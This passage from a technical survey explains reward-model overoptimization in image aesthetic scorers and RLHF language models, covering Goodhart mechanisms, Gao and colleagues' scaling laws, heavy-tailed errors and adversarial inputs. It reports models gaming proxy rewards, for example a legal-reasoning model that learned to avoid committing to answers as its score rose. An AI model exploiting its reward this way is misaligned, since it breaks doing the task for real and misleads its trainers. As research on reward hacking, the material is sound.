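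People are an imperfect check too, because attractiveness can sway their judgments of image quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. In a simulated contest between attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons.

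Preference models also tend to favor attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues altered 40 facial features one at a time and found that attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. It ranked fourth for ImageReward and was not among the top five for the LAION predictor. In one example, four preference models scored an attractive face with visible artifacts, made by a 2022 generator, higher than an unattractive face made by a 2026 generator. A human panel might well agree with them. Asking people to judge fidelity instead of aesthetic preference weakened the effect of attractiveness but did not remove it.

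## What do the measured overoptimization curves for language models show?

Language model researchers have asked people to judge outputs at increasing levels of optimization, which the studies of aesthetic scores did not do. They have also measured how the overoptimization curve changes with the scorer's size and the amount of training data.

### RLHF and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model's output is the proxy score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make answers with high proxy scores more likely.

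To measure how far the language model has moved, experimenters use KL divergence. Let q(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and p(y) the probability that the optimized model does. Then

KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y)),

where the sum covers every possible answer and the logarithm is natural. A KL divergence of 0 means that nothing has changed. At 4 nats, a typical answer from the optimized model is about 55 times as likely as it was before, since e⁴ is about 55. Many RLHF systems subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, which discourages the model from moving far.

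Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but it still changes which answers come out. Describe each answer by u, the share of the original model's answers that score below it. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the density of u is n × u^(n−1), because any of the n answers could win and the other n − 1 must then score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

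KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 2,048 answers therefore moves the model only about 6.6 nats from the original. The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score. A model that often repeats itself moves less than the formula implies, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a way to estimate the actual distance.

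### A curve with human judges

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. To find out how far they could trust their reward model, they optimized several models against an early version of it, using a different KL penalty for each. Hired judges then compared these models' summaries with ones the posters had written.

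With light optimization, people liked the summaries more. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences, which is overoptimization in the strict sense.

Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a model at a KL divergence of 250. One post came from a man who wanted to learn gymnastics and another from someone with a problem at work. Both summaries contain the misspelled phrase "stubbornly postponees" and end with a crude demand for a change of policy, though they still convey roughly what each post was about. When KL divergence was properly limited, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time.

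The same experiments show that a reward model's accuracy can drop on outputs that people also find harder to tell apart, which makes the drop hard to interpret. On summaries from a model trained only to imitate people, the larger reward model agreed with a judge 70 per cent of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. On summaries from the model trained by RLHF, the figures were 62 and 60 per cent.

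Stiennon's team also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples. When they picked samples by ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and much lower than with the reward models. Training on human choices had therefore produced a scorer that allowed more search before quality fell, though still a limited amount.

### A gold model in place of people

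Fitting a curve requires many comparisons, and human comparisons are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true judgement. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions.

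The experiment ran as follows.

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these pairs. The other 10,000 served as a test set.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimized the answers against a proxy, and the gold model scored the results.

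Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the original model averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They found that the gold score rose and then fell, and that simple formulas described it well with distance measured as d = √KL, the square root of KL divergence. The formulas' coefficients, α and β, are positive and fitted to each curve. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

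| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao's team tried versions without this flaw, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra adjustable parameter.

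### A worked example

Suppose that best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for easy arithmetic. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, where the gain is 1, which is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

| Samples drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
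| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 16 samples achieves 90 per cent of the maximum gain, and drawing 1,000 samples instead of the optimal 147 loses only 5 per cent. Near the peak, an error in choosing n therefore reduces quality only slightly. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples.

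With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at d = e³, a KL divergence of about 400 nats, so numbers fitted to one method cannot be used for the other. Best-of-n also loses its whole gain sooner relative to its peak, at four times the peak's KL divergence, compared with about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as proxies grew. Even a small fall in β matters because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

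**Data.** More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones clearly helped.

Gao's team suspected that two proxies with the same error on test comparisons would be equally robust to search, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. In evolutionary art, test accuracy had poorly predicted a critic's robustness to search. The results may differ because those critics made almost no test errors, so test accuracy could barely distinguish robust critics from fragile ones.

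A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. The larger model did not exploit the proxy faster. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

**KL penalty.** Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Different training settings may explain the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive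 to them.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak score and to decline from it. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the one before, so without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but a bad one for comparing methods.

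Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier seen something similar with human judges, who found the two methods' results about equally good at the same average reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

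### How far to trust the formulas

Gao's team chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a fit made after the fact, which many formulas can achieve, though using 60 times as many samples extended d by only 30 per cent. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This test is weaker because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

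The proxy score was harder to predict. It eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but none of the formulas tried predicted it well, and the fits underestimated it at large distances. In practice, someone running a search can see only the proxy score, not the more predictable score it stands in for.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 instead selected an explanation that a pothole lets water in and damages vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, a ranking many people would disagree with. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and human intent. The proxies and the gold model also share the GPT-3 design, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

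A check that needs fewer resources is to split the human preference data. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on each half, optimized a language model against the first, and scored it with the held-out second model. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model can score well on new prompts too, because it has learned to satisfy the wrong measure.

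Gao and colleagues interpret α mainly as reflecting random error in the proxy and β as reflecting its failures on unfamiliar answers (see the next section). Their reinforcement learning formula also implies that retraining the reward model at intervals would help (see the later discussion of remedies).

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Several newer methods train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the original model. IPO and SLiC do the same with different loss functions. Because these methods have no separate scorer to exploit, they might seem likely to avoid overoptimization.

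Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms and seven limits on how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For each algorithm, the share of model summaries that GPT-4 judged better rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew. When the limit was loose, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

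The smallest models began to decline almost at once, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline over the range tested.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about as well, and Gao's best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d. The results therefore support the finding that quality rises and then falls as d increases, but they do not favour either of Gao's formulas over the other.

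A small example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how training on comparisons alone can go wrong. Suppose two people compare answers A and B and disagree, while a third answer, C, never appears in the data. Training then requires only that A and B be equally likely. A model that gives each a probability of one half meets this requirement, but so does a model that nearly always answers C, even though the comparisons contain no evidence about whether C is good. With real language, almost every possible answer is missing from the data.

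The usual training measurements were of little use for predicting overoptimization. Among models of the same size, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had no clear relation to the quality of its own summaries.

### How much search can the data support?

Gao's team left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for it. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

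√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities, search or data, sets the limit. Beyond a certain point, increasing one doesn't help unless the other increases too.

They derive this from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. For any method of choosing answers, they prove that

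gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K follows because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit from M follows from the number of different answers in M comparisons, which is at most 2M. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best possible result is the highest of about 2pM random draws. For draws from a bell curve, the highest value increases very slowly, like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

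If p is 0.01, another invented value, then with 600 comparisons the two limits meet at about 2.6 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of 34 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, they meet at 8.7 nats, or the best of about 16,000. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises the maximum gain only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels. Their proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. The true reward equals this proxy's score on average, so its scores are not inflated, and searching harder can make the gain level off but not fall. The theorem therefore describes the best result the data allow. The decline that Gao's team measured must come from the errors of real, trained proxies.

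The experiments used trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and a gold model with 70 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared the answers in 300 pairs per prompt. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy.

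For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The result was similar when the team replaced best-of-n with a method that reweights all the answers by their proxy scores. It also held when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them, though the fits were slightly looser, at 95 to 96 per cent.

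These results are strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence that it grows as √log M. A curve based on log M alone explained 99.0 per cent in the first case, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. Each fit used only ten trained proxies.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the dataset grew by adding prompts, from two in the smallest version to 1,000 in the largest. The improvement may have come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The team did not test human preferences or retrain a language model against the proxies, and lists both as future work.

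### Curves with other shapes

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports training runs with a plateau like the one in Aouad's theorem. Reinforcement learning raised the proxy score, but gold-model scores did not support 41 to 66 per cent of the final gain. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, so the proxy score was heavily inflated without overoptimization.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the familiar rise and fall with a reward based on a list of written criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. The proxy score kept rising, to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

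In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning got worse almost immediately. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent while its proxy score rose. Accuracy may have improved before step 15, when it was first measured. The model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. Its KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, so a small KL divergence does not rule out overoptimization.

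*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues that allows for all of these outcomes, and even for a decline followed by an improvement. An imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline. If a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, best-of-n still picks the same answers it would pick using the true reward. The shape of the curve depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that a search finds.

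## Why does harder search favour a predictor's errors?

A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, and a search that keeps only the highest scores selects for both. Purely random errors usually just inflate the score. But people may judge the resulting pictures to be worse when the errors are largest for bad or unfamiliar pictures, or when the predictor responds to patterns that people can't see.

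### Selecting for luck

Let X be a picture's true value and Z the predictor's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and that both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues give the average true value of the pictures that score s:

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. Each extra point of proxy score therefore adds, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true value, which is half a point if errors vary as much as true values do.

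The table shows this for best-of-n when both averages are 0 and both variances are 1. The last column gives d, the square root of the KL divergence.

| Samples drawn (n) | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.87 |

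Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5, and half of that, about 1.8, is true value. Selecting directly on true value would give 2.5. As the search considers more candidates, the gap between the winner's score and its true value widens, but its true value does not fall on average, so this kind of noise causes score inflation rather than overoptimization.

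In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types, and they call this one regressional. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. It describes this type as the easiest to beat, because one can use the formula above to lower every score to the true value it implies. This corrects the forecast, but if all the errors have the same variance, the ranking doesn't change and the search still returns the same pictures.

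### Errors with heavy tails

How likely a high-scoring picture is to be good depends heavily on whether the predictor's errors follow a bell curve. Suppose that half of all pictures are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. A picture that scores 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The odds that it is good depend on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives the chance that a picture with a given score is good, for three invented distributions of independent errors.

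| Score | Bell curve, variance 1 (%) | Exponential tail, scale 1 (%) | Power-law tail, density falling as error⁻⁴ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 73 | 94 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 71 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 73 | 60 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 73 | 51 |

If a predictor's errors follow a bell curve, larger errors become rare so quickly that high true quality is the better explanation for an extreme score. If they follow a power law, huge errors are only slightly rarer than nearly huge ones, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. In that case, searching harder improves the pictures at first but eventually produces ones no better than random.

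*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n follows these three patterns whenever the true value has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. In the paper's simulations with very heavy tails, the true value peaked and fell within 512 samples. With milder heavy tails, it was still rising at 512, but the theorem implies that it must eventually return to the average, so a rise up to one search size doesn't guarantee that a larger search will do better.

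A high correlation between score and true value offers little protection either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate that when the errors follow a power law and the correlation is 0.9, keeping less than roughly the top 49 per cent of candidates can be counterproductive. Under the same assumption about errors, selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

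Limiting KL divergence, the usual safeguard, also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows for language models. Suppose 1/t³ of the original model's answers have an error above t, so one in a billion has an error above 1,000. An optimized model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time raises its average proxy score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it achieves the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes. With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score.

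Kwa's team looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear signs of them. One of the models, Starling, scored 16,000 answers written by a language model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the theory would predict no overoptimization, but Gao's team measured a decline. Kwa's team thinks the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

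### Errors that depend on quality

Errors that depend on a picture's true value can do harm even when they all follow a bell curve and average zero. Suppose again that half the pictures are good (true value 1) and half are bad (0). The predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on good pictures, which it predicts well, and 1.5 on bad pictures, which are stranger.

| Pictures kept (invented data) | Share that are good (%) |
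|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| Score above 1 | 66 |
| Score above 2 | 20 |
| Score above 3 | 0.1 |

This predictor would rank a random good picture above a random bad one 74 per cent of the time, which is decent for a preference model. Mild selection with it helps, but strong selection returns almost nothing but bad pictures, because only bad pictures have errors large enough to reach the highest scores.

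Gui and colleagues prove that when a predictor's errors are normally distributed but vary more at some true values than at others, best-of-n selection settles, as n grows, on the true value with the most variable errors, even if that value is worse than a random pick. One of the simulated predictors that failed this way still ranked pairs correctly 83 per cent of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors have the same average and variance at every level of quality, but heavier tails at lower levels. In that case, the result gets worse without limit as selection gets harder.

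The dark Pokémon pictures that Koncept512 scored highly look like a real example. For language models, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing programs. Such failures were uncommon, at least in a search this short.

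Harder search is more likely to reach errors that ordinary tests miss. If a predictor is wrong only for the top-scoring fraction δ of candidates, best-of-n returns one of them with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a fault in the top ten-thousandth, that probability is about 1 per cent at n = 100 and 63 per cent at n = 10,000.

### Beyond the rated pictures

Sometimes the error is systematic because the predictor has learned a rule that held among the rated pictures, and the search applies it to pictures where it no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal type, and *Embedded Agency* compares it to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating.

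Colour shows how it works. Let v be the vividness of a picture, and suppose that people's average rating is 5 + 4v − 2v², which peaks at v = 1. If all the rated photographs have v between 0 and 0.5, their ratings climb from 5 to 6.5, and the straight line 5 + 3v fits them to within about 0.1. A predictor that has learned this line is accurate on every picture like those in its training set. The search then increases v:

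| Vividness v (invented data) | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 |

Up to v = 1, the score is inflated but the pictures still improve. After that, the search makes them worse. Collecting more ratings of similar photographs would reduce random error but help little here, because the missing information is about pictures that nobody rated. Gao and colleagues give an example from text. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They had seen optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

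Their example also has a causal version. Long answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it. Likewise, a careful contest photographer may choose both a good subject and a sharp lens, but sharpening a picture doesn't make a dull subject more interesting. Gao's team expects such errors to behave much like random noise, inflating the score without lowering quality.

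### What the score leaves out

A predictor can be right about every feature it measures and still mislead a search if it ignores others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a case in which a person cares about several attributes, the score includes only some of them, and limited resources mean that increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The paper proves that if the search converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the search could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute, so the search would not have converged.

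One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement. Suppose the two scored attributes start at 1 each and the two unscored ones at 7 each, and that none can go below 0 (these numbers are added here for illustration). The true value is then 16. As the search shifts resources to the scored attributes, keeping the two in each pair equal, the true value rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then drops to 14.1, when the scored attributes are at 7.07 and the others at 0. The score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

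The early gain occurs because the scored attributes were scarce at first and easy to improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the eventual loss has no limit. Roughly, these are that raising any attribute far enough always takes more resources than the gain is worth, and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the search could hold the omitted attributes fixed, a suitable score would not be overoptimized.

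For pictures, the aesthetic score doesn't take the prompt into account, which is consistent with the disappearance of a fly from an optimized image in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. But leaving a feature out of the score isn't enough to cause its loss. If a picture could become more colourful without losing the fly, a search on colour would not favour removing it. The harm requires either a trade-off between scored and unscored features or a search that changes many features at once with nothing to keep the unscored ones in place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, is therefore too general in arguing that stronger optimization systematically forces a model's outputs into the region the scorer doesn't measure.

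In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on the CLIP score alone and tracked other scores. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4 per cent, while the score from HPS, a preference model, had fallen by less than 0.1 per cent. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3 per cent, HPS had fallen by 2.8 per cent, and another preference model's score had fallen by 4.4 per cent. A separate measure of fit to the prompt rose by 6.2 per cent, so the pictures probably became more relevant, but at the expense of something people value.

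The best attainable score differs from prompt to prompt, and once a prompt has no better pictures left to find, any further rise in score has to come from the predictor's errors. Because of this variation, Ba's team also blames training methods that set one target score for all prompts. But in the formula they criticise, the method subtracts the score from a constant target, so the target has no effect on the gradient.

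### Adversarial directions

The faults so far are visible in the picture, but a predictor can also respond to changes that people don't notice. These changes can have a large effect on the score because an image has so many adjustable values. Suppose each of N pixel values raises or lowers the score by g per unit increase. Moving every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score adds N × g × ε. Moving each one by ε in a random direction typically changes the score by only √N × g × ε, because most of the effects cancel.

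For a picture of 256 by 144 pixels, N is 110,592 and √N is about 333, so a gradient step is about 333 times as effective as a typical random change of the same size. The best of 10,000 random changes would be only about 4 times as effective as a typical one. Real networks are not linear, but over small changes they are often close enough to linear for the comparison to hold.

Kwa and colleagues measured how improbable such inputs can be in text. They searched for sequences that Starling scores highly, using gradients to choose which pieces of text to swap. The best sequence scored 2.24, against 0.33 for the language model's ordinary output. The language model would produce that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so best-of-n would need around 10⁵⁸² draws to find it.

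Gao's team uses "adversarial" in another sense, to describe an optimized model that actively manipulates its scorer. They did not expect this in their experiments because their models were not capable enough. An image search can find an adversarial pattern without that ability, just by following the score.

### What each kind of search can reach

The table is partly inference, since the experiments used different predictors and generators.

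| Search | Pictures unlike the rated ones | Adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Only kinds the generator already makes fairly often | Almost never |
| Evolution of a latent code | Yes, by accumulating small changes | Possible, but slow |
| Gradient ascent on a latent code or starting noise | Yes, and it can push the noise outside what the generator handles well | Those the generator can produce |
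| Retraining the generator | Yes, because the generator's own range shifts | Possible |
| Gradient ascent on pixels | Yes, including static | Easily |

As soon as a search has two candidates to compare, it favours those whose scores are too high through random error. Best-of-n does little more than this, because it can only return pictures the generator would have produced anyway. This limits how far it can exploit the predictor's errors, but not always enough, as the dark Pokémon pictures showed. Evolution can reach pictures that would practically never appear in a random sample, and given enough generations it can assemble an adversarial pattern, as Fernando and colleagues found when they evolved pixels.

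A generator helps because a search over 100 latent numbers can't adjust 110,592 pixel values independently, and most of the changes it can make are visible, such as a different shape or colour. The search can still find some adversarial images, such as the dog that Liu and colleagues' search made CLIP score as a cat. It can also find pictures that the generator makes well but the predictor scores too highly, such as a garish sunset.

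### Reading the fitted curves

Gao and colleagues use the same distinctions to interpret α and β, the coefficients of their fitted curves. In the best-of-n table at the start of this section, the winner's true value is always a little over 0.9 × d and its proxy score is about 1.9 × d. Independent bell-curve noise thus produces two nearly straight lines, with true value rising less steeply than proxy score and β close to zero. Accordingly, they interpret the difference between the proxy score's slope and α as the regressional effect. Because such noise can't make the gold score fall, they expect β to come mainly from extremal effects, and they take its decline in larger reward models as a sign of greater robustness.

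This is an interpretation, because the experiments did not vary the two kinds of error separately. Heavy tails would also bend the curve downwards, and so would errors that depend on quality, which is the explanation Kwa's team favours. The formula for reinforcement learning also contains log d, so its α depends on the unit of KL divergence. Converting from nats to bits turns α into about 0.83 × (α + 0.18β), which includes part of β, so α can't measure random error alone. The best-of-n formula does not have this problem, so the interpretation is at least consistent there.

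## Do the language-model curves apply to image search?

Given α and β for a language model and its reward model, Gao and colleagues' formulas predict when further optimization will make the answers worse, but nobody appears to have fitted either formula to image generation. Image experiments also measure optimization pressure and quality in so many ways that their results share no common scale. The general shape of the curves is easier to compare.

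| | Evolved art | CLIP guidance | Noise optimization | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the search raises | NIMA's score, or a classifier's confidence that an image is a painting | CLIP score | Aesthetic score, or a preference model's score | A reward model's score |
| What keeps outputs realistic | A GAN or a drawing program | A generator or a set of strokes, often with scoring over altered copies | A diffusion model, sometimes with limits on the noise | The original model as a starting point, sometimes with a KL penalty |
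| Measure of pressure | Generations, images scored | Guidance scale, steps | Steps, proxy score | KL divergence |
| Judge | 31 people for the final images of one experiment; otherwise the researchers | People, at each method's best scale; otherwise the researchers | Mostly other scorers; people for finished images | Usually a larger model; sometimes people |
| Shape found | The score rose, and preference ended at chance | A better match to the text, but by less than the score implied; one run improved and then got worse | Held-out scores fell in a search on the aesthetic score, but rose and levelled off in one on PickScore | Usually a rise and then a fall |

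### Converting numbers of images into nats

Best-of-n is the only image search method with a simple formula for KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that this formula can give a value far too high when outputs repeat. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence from its original distribution can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps rising with n. The formula is nearly exact when n samples are very unlikely to include a repeat. Diffusion models start from continuous noise and almost never produce the same image twice, so the formula should be accurate for them.

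| Images to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d = √KL | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.43 | The search that picked almost uniformly dark Pokémon pictures |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | The best-of-64 test of ImageReward |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | A contact sheet of 16 by 16 pictures |
| 375 | 4.9 | 2.22 | As many images as 25 generations of 15 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | As many random codes as FuseDream scores before it starts blending |

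Choosing from 10,000 images instead of 64 takes 156 times as much computation but increases d by only about 60 per cent.

### Why an evolutionary run is not best-of-n

Hall and Yaman's runs had 25 generations of 15 images, but the winners were not the best of 375 independent draws, because most candidates after the first generation descended from images that had already scored well. The count of 375 also leaves out the roughly 18,000 codes that each run scored in its hill climb.

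Suppose, for example, that a latent code has 100 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is their sum. A step-by-step search starts from a random code. For each number in turn, it draws two replacements and keeps the highest of the three values. This takes 201 images. The highest of three draws averages 0.85, so the final sum is about 85, or 8.5 standard deviations above the average score.

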